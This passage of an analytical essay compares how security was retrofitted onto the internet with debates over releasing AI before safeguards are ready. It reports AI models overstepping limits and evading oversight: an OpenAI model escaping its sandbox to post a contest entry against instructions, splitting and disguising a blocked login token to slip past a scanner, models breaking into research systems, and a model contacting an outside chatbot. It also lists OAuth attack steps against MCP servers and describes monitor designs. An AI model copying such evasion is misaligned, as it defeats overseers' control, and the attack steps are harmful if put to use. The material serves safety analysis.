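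Buyers give companies little reason to do otherwise, because they can't easily tell good security from bad. Anderson and Moore compare this with a town where half the used cars are worth $2,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Nobody will sell a good car for the average price of $1,500, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls to about $1,000. Similarly, the operator of a secured network would have had trouble charging extra for protection that customers couldn't judge.

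This explains the software industry of the 1990s better than the ARPANET of 1983. ARPA was not selling anything and could make its contractors wait. Cerf was in a hurry to see the protocols work, not to beat a competitor. The economic pressure became much stronger when companies began to sell internet software and connections to the public, but by then TCP/IP's design was long settled.

The objection about programmers also depends on the kind of security. If every program had needed permission to contact another host, people would have found it harder to invent new services such as the web. Encryption inside TCP, however, could have left programmers' work almost unchanged. Anderson's argument is therefore strong against strict access control but much weaker against encryption that works without anyone having to notice it.

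It also depends on a version 3 being possible. Microsoft could improve Windows and sell the new version to its customers. Once the network had spread beyond ARPA's control, TCP/IP had no owner who could do the same, so shipping first was riskier for the internet than for a company.

### Secured systems that spread

Several systems with built-in encryption did become popular. GSM phones encrypted calls from the start and reached billions of people. Skype began offering free calls over the internet in 2003 and encrypted them without asking its users to do anything. A blog post, *The overengineering and non-deployment of SSL/TLS*, ranks Skype's encryption alongside that used on websites as the most successful available to the public. At the time, nearly all other internet calls were unprotected. SSH replaced older programs for remote login. Rosasco and Larochelle's *Lessons from the Success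 of SSH* found that this was partly because SSH did the same job and was easier to use.

People chose GSM to get a mobile phone and Skype to make free calls, and they got encryption whether or not they wanted it. In each case, one organisation supplied the keys or ran the accounts, so users never had to manage keys. In the model, s was close to zero for both systems.

These examples show that encryption need not stop a network from growing, but they come from a time when it used a negligible share of a computer's power. In 1983 that share would still have been noticeable. PEM had strong encryption and official backing, but hardly anybody joined because users had to do the work.

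The secured network with the best chance in 1983 would therefore have looked more like GSM than PEM. ARPA would have run the key server, Berkeley Unix would have included fast DES code, switched on from the start, and researchers would have typed the same commands as before. But ARPA's key server would have suited the internet only until rival organisations joined, whereas a phone company can keep issuing keys to its own customers however many it has.

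## Adding protection later

Leaving protection out of TCP/IP in 1983 did little harm if engineers could easily add it later. Four protections that they added to the working internet give an idea of how hard this was: SSH for remote login, HTTPS for websites, DNSSEC for domain names and RPKI for routing. HTTPS now covers nearly all web traffic, while DNSSEC protects only a small share of domains.

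### Remote login

Before SSH, people usually logged in to remote computers with programs that sent their passwords unencrypted. To switch, an administrator installed SSH on the remote computer and the user installed it on their own. Nobody else had to change anything, and the old program could keep running for users who weren't ready. Bellovin (2004), in *Cryptography and the Internet*, attributed SSH's success to the fact that it needed "no infrastructure", such as a certificate issuer or a key server.

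SSH directly benefited the people who installed it. An administrator who had read CERT's 1994 warning about stolen passwords could use it to protect one host without waiting for the rest of the internet. SSH was in wide use years before the IETF published it as a standard in 2006.

SSH was also an easy case, because most of its users were technically skilled. Bellovin called it very important but confined to niche markets, since most people no longer logged in to remote computers. Attackers had also begun guessing passwords over SSH's encrypted connections.

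### Websites

HTTPS sends web pages through TLS. The IETF published TLS in 1999 and its rules for using TLS on the web in 2000. Browsers already supported encryption, so a website could start protecting its visitors on its own. Online shops did so, partly because the payment card industry required it. But in 2004, Bellovin found that people encrypted virtually no web traffic except credit card numbers.

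To offer HTTPS, a site's owner had to buy a certificate, install it correctly and remember to renew it. A newspaper gained little from doing so, because eavesdropping mainly harmed its readers. In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, Felt, Barnes and colleagues counted a site as using HTTPS by default if it redirected visitors from its unencrypted address to the encrypted one. In February 2017, half of the top websites still did not use HTTPS by default, and most smaller sites did not support it at all. But the number of top sites that used it by default had doubled in a year.

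Let's Encrypt, a free certificate issuer, had removed most of the work. In its usual procedure, software on the web server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt tells it to put a particular file on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the file, it issues the certificate. The file proves that the applicant controls the site but not who the applicant is, so nobody has to check identity documents. By January 2017 Let's Encrypt had more than 20 million active certificates.

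Browser makers put pressure on the remaining sites in early 2017, when Chrome and Firefox began warning people against typing passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages. These warnings came too late to explain the doubling, unless site owners switched in anticipation of them. Google had also begun ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher in its search results, so it is hard to tell how much each measure contributed.

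The US government provides a clearer test because a White House policy required HTTPS on a defined group of sites. The federal technology office 18F (2017) found that executive branch domains supporting HTTPS went from a clear minority to a clear majority after the policy, and that the government overtook the private sector.

Qrator's *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (2026) reports that more than 95 per cent of web traffic uses HTTPS. The share of sites that use it may be lower, since large sites account for much of the traffic. In April 2018, Thompson, Savage and colleagues wrote that most page visits used HTTPS only because a minority of popular sites supported it.

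Even the share of page visits that are encrypted depends on how people browse. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who each open the same nine unencrypted pages from an encrypted search page. One opens each result in a new tab, so one page load in ten is encrypted. The other goes back and reloads the search page before opening each result, so half of the page loads are encrypted.

HTTPS also has a weakness because it was added to the web later. Sites have kept their old unencrypted addresses working, so an attacker can intercept a visitor's first request before the site redirects it. Browser makers therefore include a built-in list of sites to contact only over HTTPS, and 18F urged agencies to add their domains to it.

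### Domain names

To find a website, a computer sends its name to a server called a resolver, which asks the servers responsible for that name for the address. An attacker who forges their answer can send the user to the wrong machine. DNSSEC prevents this with a chain of signatures:

1. The domain's owner, or the company that hosts its records, signs the records with a private key.
2. The owner sends a fingerprint of the matching public key to the registry that runs the parent domain, such as .com, usually through the company that sold the name.
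3. The registry signs and publishes the fingerprint. The root of the domain system vouches for the registry's own key in the same way.
4. The resolver checks the whole chain and rejects an answer that fails.

The IETF published the first version of DNSSEC in 1997 and the current one in 2005. According to Bellovin, the original design had problems because nobody had designed the domain name system to be secured, and because DNSSEC's designers did not really understand how operators ran that system.

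DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain's records are signed and the resolver checks the signatures. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, gives 2025 rates of 36 per cent for checking and 7 per cent for signing. If checking and signing were independent and every domain were equally popular, DNSSEC would protect only about 2.5 per cent of lookups.

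Signing can also make a domain unreachable. If the registry publishes the wrong fingerprint, the domain stops working for everyone whose resolver checks signatures, and correcting the mistake may not help until stored copies expire. HTTPS has also reduced the benefit of signing, because an attacker's server normally has no valid certificate for the name it is impersonating.

Few domain owners choose DNSSEC, but many have it because their hosting company turned it on. CircleID's *How DNS Hosting Defaults Shape DNSSEC Adoption* describes an October 2026 survey of 257 million domains, excluding country domains such as Sweden's .se. It found that 5.0 per cent were secured with DNSSEC. The share was 89 per cent at Spaceship, which turns it on by default, and 97 per cent at Squarespace, which almost certainly does too. At GoDaddy, where customers have to ask for it, the share was 0.3 per cent of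 47.1 million domains.

These companies' customers may differ, but hardly by enough to explain a 300-fold gap. If GoDaddy matched Squarespace's rate, the overall share would rise from 5 to about 23 per cent. Even companies that sell domain names mostly don't use DNSSEC on their own domains. CircleID's *Registrars Must Offer DNSSEC, but Fewer Than One in Ten Use It* reports that 9.46 per cent of 698 sellers' own domains use it.

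Registries can automate the second step by collecting new fingerprints themselves. They can trust a new key if the owner has signed it with the old one. Several country registries already do this successfully. The registries for .com and other general domains need approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain system, before they can do the same. Since .com contains 42 per cent of the world's domains, ICANN's decision could matter more than millions of decisions by individual owners.

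### Routing

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to the site's addresses. The company's provider passed the announcement on, and YouTube traffic from around the world went to Pakistan for roughly two hours, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026).

RPKI is meant to stop this. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of the networks that may announce it, and other networks reject announcements that contradict the record. The regional registries began issuing certificates in 2011, and the IETF published the main standards in 2012.

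A network can protect its own addresses at little risk by publishing a record, but checking other networks' routes is riskier because a mistake can block legitimate traffic. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 60.3 per cent of IPv4 routes had a valid record, but only 26.6 per cent of measuring points were on networks that filtered out invalid routes.

That quarter protects many of the others. A false route has to pass through large carriers to spread widely, so if they reject it, the smaller networks behind them never receive it. IPinfo counted how many of the routers that supply data to public collections could see each route. The typical count was 596 for a valid route, 595 for one with no record, and two for an invalid one.

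A few organisations can also publish records for many networks. According to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*, China's coverage rose from 4 to 81 per cent between April and July 2026, when its national registry published records for the country's large providers. One record grew from 69 entries to 19,975. Such records still need care, since a faulty one in North Korea cut off the country's entire internet.

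Estimates of worldwide coverage differ. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) reports that coverage first reached a majority of IPv4 routes on 1 May 2024. IPinfo found valid records for 70.3 per cent of address blocks in September 2026, up from 54.0 per cent a year earlier. But an automated report on a mailing list of RIPE, the European network operators' forum, found them for only 55 per cent of IPv4 blocks (595,484 of 1,083,516) in October 2026.

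The lower figure comes from a single router in Japan, while IPinfo counted about 1.6 million blocks. IPinfo's additional blocks could explain the gap only if nearly all of them had valid records, so the two sources probably also classify some blocks differently. The higher figure is more plausible, because APNIC's share was already 60 per cent before China's sudden rise. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) also cites a separate count of 67 per cent in June.

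RPKI checks only whether the network a route supposedly starts from is authorised, so an attacker can pass the check by putting the authorised network's number at the start of a false route.

### Why some retrofits spread faster

| Retrofit | Date of standard | Who had to act | Who benefited | Latest adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | 2006, in use from 1995 | The two ends of a connection | The same two ends | Normal for logging in to servers |
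| HTTPS | 2000 | Website owners, since browsers were ready | Mostly visitors, also online shops | Over 95% of web traffic |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Domain owners, hosts, registries and resolvers | Users whose resolvers check signed names | 5% of general domains signed |
| RPKI | 2012 | Address holders and carriers | Address holders and their users | 55–70% of routes signed |

SSH spread quickly because any two users could benefit from it even if nobody else used it. HTTPS spread more slowly because, although a website could adopt it alone, each site gained little from doing so. Most sites waited until certificates were free and browsers made sites without one look unsafe.

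When adopters gain little, a few companies can still make a protection common by turning it on by default for everyone. The best evidence is the differences between DNSSEC hosts, because they all used the same technology. The default also has to work without further effort. Manufacturers put IPsec into IPv6 equipment, but it did nothing until somebody supplied keys.

RPKI might have stalled like DNSSEC, since it also depends on some people signing and others checking. It did better because a few carriers and registries could act for thousands of networks. A few organizations can't do the same for source address validation, because it works best close to the sender.

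### Was Cerf right?

Vint Cerf told the South China Morning Post that adding public-key cryptography to the internet had been relatively easy, and easier than giving it more addresses. His comparison holds up well for the web. IPv6, which the IETF published in 1998, still reaches only about half of internet users, according to Bucknall and colleagues, while HTTPS covers nearly all web traffic.

Cerf's statement that security "is retrofittable into the internet" is much less convincing for shared systems such as domain names. DNSSEC, the security extension for domain names, has been adopted less widely than IPv6. Cerf's other example, login with a second code as well as a password, again needs only a website and its users to cooperate, and it does not help a router identify a false route.

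Even on the web, where protection could be added later, adding it took a long time. Seventeen years after the standard was published, half of the top sites still did not use HTTPS by default.

### The cost of the delay

The total cost of attacks is a poor measure of the harm, because it includes attacks that, like the Morris worm, would have worked on an encrypted network. Bucknall and colleagues mention three such attacks, the Love Bug of 2000, Code Red of 2001 and Mydoom of 2004, which took billions of dollars to combat. The Love Bug and Mydoom spread mainly through e-mail attachments that people opened, and Code Red exploited a fault in Microsoft's web server software.

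Much of the cost of junk mail should not be counted as a cost of adding protection later either. Bellovin pointed out that most spam came from computers that attackers had taken over, and that these attackers could steal any secret key stored there. He quoted Gene Spafford's comparison of internet encryption to an armoured car carrying card details from someone in a cardboard box to someone on a park bench.

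A fair estimate of what it cost to leave protection out would compare the internet as built with a secured version. Suppose attacks on the real internet cost L₀ and the retrofits cost R. On the secured version, attacks would have cost L₁ and the built-in protection would have cost B. Leaving protection out then cost (L₀ + R) − (L₁ + B). With the invented values L₀ = 100, R = 10, L₁ = 85 and B = 15, the difference is 10, a tenth of the losses from attacks on the real internet.

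L₁ is particularly hard to estimate, because criminals who could no longer read passwords on the network would have tried harder to break into computers. B should also include the value of any growth that the protection would have delayed. If the secured internet had grown much more slowly, leaving protection out could have been a net gain.

Responsibility also shifts over time. By 2015, website owners had been able to use HTTPS for fifteen years, so an owner who left a site unencrypted was partly responsible if somebody stole data from it. The original design still deserves some of the blame, because it made unencrypted traffic normal. Bucknall and colleagues note that people used to an insecure product may refuse to pay extra for a secure one, even if they would have paid the higher price if it had been the only option.

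The totals also miss some of the harm that encryption would have prevented. Victims notice a worm that shuts down their computers, and they can count their losses. But copying packets from a cable leaves the originals untouched, so victims of eavesdropping may never know they have a loss to report.

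## What the history implies for releasing AI before its safeguards

The slow spread of protections like HTTPS and DNSSEC has become evidence in a debate about artificial intelligence. The full argument runs roughly like this:

1. Early design choices become hard to change once many people depend on a technology.
2. A safeguard therefore costs more to add after release than before.
3. AI resembles the internet in both respects.
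4. Developers should therefore hold back new AI capabilities until the safeguards work.

The last line is a safeguards-first policy. Under the opposite policy, deploy-first, developers release the technology and fix its dangers as people use it.

### Who makes the argument

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), uses the internet as one of its historical cases. It argues that the internet's designers wrote the protocols for a small, trusted community, and that the chance to secure the foundations had passed by the time the network became commercial. It urges governments to act early on AI because such opportunities "do not remain open indefinitely".

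Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. Their main example is the Morris worm, which would have spread on an encrypted network too. Their example of an early warning is a 1976 article on 339 computer crimes, but the problem it described was badly organised operating systems, which better protocols would not have fixed. They also put the annual cost of the missed opportunity at "millions of dollars", but estimate consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which is between $270 billion and $1.2 trillion for an economy of about $30 trillion. They don't estimate how much of that loss a more secure design would have prevented.

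The California experts recommend risk assessments, more published information, outside testing and a system for reporting incidents, but they do not conclude that companies should hold back their models. They also concede that AI developers can test in isolation and have more control over deployment than the internet's designers had.

Bucknall and colleagues make a narrower comparison in their October 2026 paper, applying the internet's history to the protocols that connect other software to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. They warn that neglecting security early could become steadily more expensive to correct, and propose free security tools, safer default settings and purchasing rules. They don't ask developers to stop releasing agents either.

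Internet history supports the second premise only in part. Faster computers made encryption easier to add later, but the growing number of independent owners made coordination harder. Coordination mattered little for SSH, which needed only two willing parties, but a great deal for DNSSEC. For an AI safeguard, the number of separate organisations that have to change something therefore predicts the difficulty caused by delay better than the age of the technology does.

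### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the best test of the comparison so far, because it does for AI agents much of what TCP/IP did for computers. To look up a customer's record, an agent has to call the program, or tool, that holds it. Developers used to write a separate connection for each pairing of agent and tool. With MCP, the tool's developer runs a small program called a server, which describes the tool's functions to any agent and accepts requests in a standard format. For ten agents and 100 tools, developers write 110 pieces of software instead of up to 1,000. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and by 2026 the protocol supported more than 170,000 tools.

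The first version of MCP did not require remote servers to check who was calling. Anthropic had designed it mainly for tools on the user's own computer, where this mattered less. A revision in March 2025 added OAuth, which lets people give one program access to their account in another without revealing their password. Bucknall and colleagues call this optional, whereas Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, call it mandatory for authentication over the web. Both descriptions fit if servers did not have to use authorisation, but those that used it over the web had to use OAuth.

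Before a program can use OAuth, it normally has to register with the service. Doing this by hand for every combination of agent and server would have been impractical, so MCP recommended dynamic client registration, in which programs register themselves. A careless server then allows the following attack:

1. The attacker registers a program and gives an address of their own for the server's replies.
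2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the server's genuine login page.
3. The victim logs in and approves the request.
4. The server sends a one-time code to the attacker's address.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for access to the victim's account.

The server could prevent this by restricting the reply addresses it accepts. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found flaws in dynamic registration on 115 of them (96.6 per cent). All 119 had at least one security flaw.

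The 96.6 per cent figure comes only from servers that supported dynamic registration. The researchers began with 1,118 of these and excluded most of them, often because they were duplicates or did not work. They also excluded 316 because strict company access controls kept the researchers out, and those servers may well have been better protected. The result is strong evidence that developers had trouble implementing dynamic registration safely, but it does not show that the same share of all MCP servers with authorisation is insecure.

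In a larger, more representative count from the same study, 40.55 per cent of 7,973 live remote servers required no authentication. Most of those the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names and addresses.

MCP's maintainers began to replace dynamic registration in November 2025. They now prefer to have a program identify itself through a document at a web address its developer controls. But they kept the old method as a fallback because, within a year of MCP's launch, existing software already depended on it. For the same reason, web servers supported weak export ciphers for years.

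A second dispute concerned servers on the user's own computer. In April 2026 the firm OX Security pointed out that MCP's official software starts such a server by running whatever command is in a settings file, so anyone who can change the file can run a program of their choice. One proposed fix, starting only servers with a verified description, would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Anthropic answered that MCP is designed on the assumption that the settings are trustworthy, and that application developers are responsible for protecting them. That division of labour is reasonable for careful developers, but it leaves each of them to add the protection separately, and on the internet many programs ended up with none.

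Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP are present, but say they "do not empirically establish" that one exists. The flaws that Zhou and colleagues found do not establish one either, because a deficit in this sense means that the flaws are getting harder to fix. Researchers could test this by measuring how quickly servers abandon dynamic registration and whether each later change takes longer to spread.

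So far the protocol itself has been easy to change. Its maintainers had published at least five versions by July 2026, twenty months after the launch, while the internet still uses a packet format from the 1970s. Two lead maintainers have the final say and hold their positions for life. Bucknall and colleagues worry about this concentration of power but acknowledge that it might help security, since two people can decide on a change that a large committee would argue over for years. However, the maintainers cannot make the owners of old servers install the change.

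### The case for deploying first

Developers cannot foresee every way a new system will fail, so some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's answer, which it calls iterative deployment, is to give a few people access, watch what happens, fix the faults and then expand access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives OpenAI's most detailed example, a model that could work on a problem for very long periods without supervision.

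OpenAI let its staff use the model under monitoring after it passed the company's usual tests. In one task, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off outside systems, and then submitted its entry.

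In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program ran. A safeguard that approved each action separately could miss this, because each step might look harmless.

OpenAI withdrew access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access.

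This is good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss. But OpenAI had limited the model to its own staff and was monitoring them, so the episode supports a small release before a large one, not a public release before the safeguards are ready. The pause also did not undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry, but other contestants had already seen the model's method and went on to use it in record-breaking entries. This did no harm, but a dangerous method would have been just as hard to take back.

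Learning from use also requires someone with a reason to act on the lessons. Robert Morris reported a weakness in TCP sequence numbers in 1985, but most software vendors did little about it until Kevin Mitnick's attack. A company that runs its own model and has to answer for the model's failures has a stronger incentive to fix them than those vendors had, at least when the harm falls on its customers or becomes public.

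In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a different reason not to rely on holding AI back. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when someone has a dangerous model. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected part of AI safety. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether or not the attacker used AI.

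Rishi Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, and the two positions are compatible because a government can set rules early and still prepare for them to fail. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide useful time, but object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. They expect the speed at which AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

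*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with electricity and the internet. If that comparison is right, internet history is fairly encouraging. People got enormous value from an insecure network and protected themselves with patches, firewalls and encryption as problems arose. But building those defences took decades, and fixing problems as they arise is of little use against a harm from which nobody can recover.

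### The case for safeguards first

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that a system far more capable than people would very likely pursue goals of its own, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if companies build such a system with anything like current methods. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI.

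If this is correct, iterative deployment fails at its most important step, fixing the fault, because nobody would be left to do it. The internet offers no precedent for this, since its users survived even the worst attacks and repaired their computers. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species, and the argument depends on several disputed steps. Still, even a small chance of extinction could justify a long delay.

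OpenAI also requires safeguards first for less extreme dangers. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) names Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

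Some AI safeguards have to be in place before training and testing, not only before release. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was one OpenAI had no plans to release, so a rule about release would not have covered it. The internet's designers never faced this problem, because an unreleased draft of TCP could not have broken into anyone's computer.

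OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

OpenAI described its revised procedures in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A detailed Japanese-language account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists three stages. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop the training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient.

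| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests on isolated computers | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation of misuse |

Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI says alignment alone is not yet dependable enough to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on isolation in the research stage.

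Isolation can fail as well. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a faulty domain name setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central switch that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though the switch doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to give that order.

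In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for going further, by requiring developers to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as is done in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI, because each increase in ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

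OpenAI still makes the final decision about its own models, but outside scrutiny has begun to increase. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce independently examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

OpenAI therefore combines the two policies. It requires certain safeguards before each step and uses what it learns in that step to improve them. OpenAI recommends much the same to governments in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which asks them to agree on safeguards now and strengthen them with experience. Most of the practical disagreement is about how much evidence a developer should need before each step and who should judge it.

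### When waiting is worth it

Suppose a developer could wait T months for a safeguard, losing a benefit b each month. Releasing the AI first would add R to the eventual cost of the safeguard and raise the probability of a serious failure by p. If that failure would do harm H, waiting is better when R + pH > bT.

With the invented values b = 10, T = 12, R = 30 and p = 1 per cent, waiting costs 120. If H is 5,000, releasing first costs 80, so the developer should release. If H is 50,000, releasing first costs 530, so the developer should wait. The internet's history is mainly evidence about R, the added cost of a late safeguard. It provides much less evidence about p and H, which are the subject of the sharpest disagreements about AI.

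The length of the wait depends on whether the safeguard exists yet. In 1983 ARPA could have bought DES chips or paid programmers to write faster code, so it could have made a rough estimate of T. Nobody can say when alignment will be reliable. If the wait in the second example were ten years instead of one, the loss from waiting would be 1,200 and an early release would look better. But the released system would also run without the safeguard for ten years, and if that raised p to 10 per cent, the loss from releasing first would be 5,030 and waiting would again be better. The absence of a safeguard increases the loss under both policies. It favours delay only when the possible harm is very large, or when the developer can't find a safer way to use the system in the meantime.

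When people use an AI model through a company's website, the company can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. TCP/IP had no owner who could do that after it spread beyond ARPA. This difference favours a deploy-first approach for hosted models, because it lowers R and shortens the time a fault remains in use.

The advantage disappears if the developer lets people download the model, since nobody can recall the copies or make their owners install a correction. A downloadable model is worse than the early internet in this respect, because ARPA could at least cut off a host. Outsiders can also imitate a hosted model by training another on its answers, and 日本時事新聞 lists such copying among the things OpenAI looks for after release.

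Fast adoption is a reason to build safeguards first, because the period when changes are easy may be short. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 possible MCP servers in February 2026, about fifteen months after MCP launched. The internet took roughly two decades to reach that many hosts. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, since a host was an expensive computer and an MCP server may be a few pages of code written in an afternoon. Small programs are also easier to replace, but thousands of separate owners still have to replace them.

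Bucknall and colleagues conclude that we should expect agent protocols to be at least as hard to secure as the internet has been. That seems too strong. The rapid spread of agents does make coordination harder, but agents run on frequently updated software, and a few companies supply much of it.

The most important difference is whether people can reverse the harm. A company can change a stolen password, but it can't undo the theft of 5,000 customer records. Most losses on the internet were limited even when they were permanent. An AI model that helped somebody make a biological weapon could do far greater damage before anyone withdrew it. Where such harm is plausible, H is large enough to justify a considerable delay. The same reasoning favours releasing a model that can do only minor harm, such as writing bad e-mails.

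The internet's weaknesses increase the possible harm from AI. OpenAI's policy proposals mention insecure software, weak access controls and neglected maintenance. These problems have persisted for decades, and a model like Astra could exploit them quickly. Fixing them would lower H for every model, including those whose developers take few precautions. This is a strong practical argument for resilience, whatever one thinks about release.

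Finally, a delay protects people only if other developers wait too. If a rival would release a similar model anyway, waiting might lower the probability of the serious failure by only 0.1 percentage points instead of 1. In the example with H = 50,000, the loss from releasing first then falls from 530 to 80, less than the 120 lost by waiting.

Few companies can build the most capable models, so an agreement among them is easier than one among the millions of computer owners on the internet of 1995, though harder than in 1983, when ARPA could set a date by itself. The companies also differ widely in how much they do about safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe, so a voluntary agreement among only the most careful companies would leave out developers on three continents.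 OpenAI has called for collective action by the leading laboratories, combined with government measures to change their incentives and help monitor them. The small number of companies makes it easier to put safeguards before release only if such an arrangement covers the careless ones.

### Three kinds of AI safeguard

A single rule for all safeguards would ignore large differences in how long developers would have to wait and how much they would have to pay.

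| Safeguard | Early internet example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and available | Source address validation | Authentication on MCP servers with private data |
| Costly but known | DES encryption between hosts in 1983 | Continuous monitoring of capable models |
| Not yet invented | Public-key cryptography in early 1974 | Alignment reliable enough to need no other protection |

Developers have little excuse for releasing a system without the protections that are easy to add. Checking a secret key before answering a request is routine, and 29 per cent of the servers that Zhou and colleagues counted used a fixed key or token of this kind. Adding such protections would usually delay a release by a matter of days. But networks neglected source address validation for decades although it was also easy to add, so advising developers to include these protections is unlikely to be enough.

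Bucknall and colleagues suggest that MCP's official development software could warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server, and that large companies and government agencies could insist on verification. Such rules should require the protection to be switched on and working, because the IPv6 rule only required manufacturers to include IPsec and achieved little. MCP's official list of servers does not yet include scanning of their code, which has been left for a later version.

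Monitoring is a harder case because it uses a lot of computing power. In OpenAI's system, simple detectors first check the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

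The burden of monitoring may not shrink as it did for encryption. A DES calculation stayed the same while computers became faster, but a monitor has to keep up with models that become more capable. Using a fifth more computing is still reasonable for a model that can break into well-protected systems, but would probably be a waste for one that sorts holiday photographs. A requirement that depends on a model's abilities, like OpenAI's own, therefore makes more sense than one that applies to all AI.

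Rules can't make developers install safeguards that haven't been invented. Developers lack both reliable alignment and a dependable defence against tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description and the agent follows them. Bucknall and colleagues consider authentication essential for MCP but probably not sufficient, because an agent with a valid key can still follow hidden instructions. In the meantime, developers can limit the damage by restricting what an agent can access. OpenAI also limits some of its most dangerous cybersecurity and biology capabilities to vetted users.

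These restrictions help for a while, but like ciphers, they become less secure over time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI considered its safety rules out of date and was rewriting them. A sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain the next one. If a developer cannot show that the restrictions will contain a model capable of irreversible harm, and nobody has invented better ones, the only safeguard left is to delay building it.
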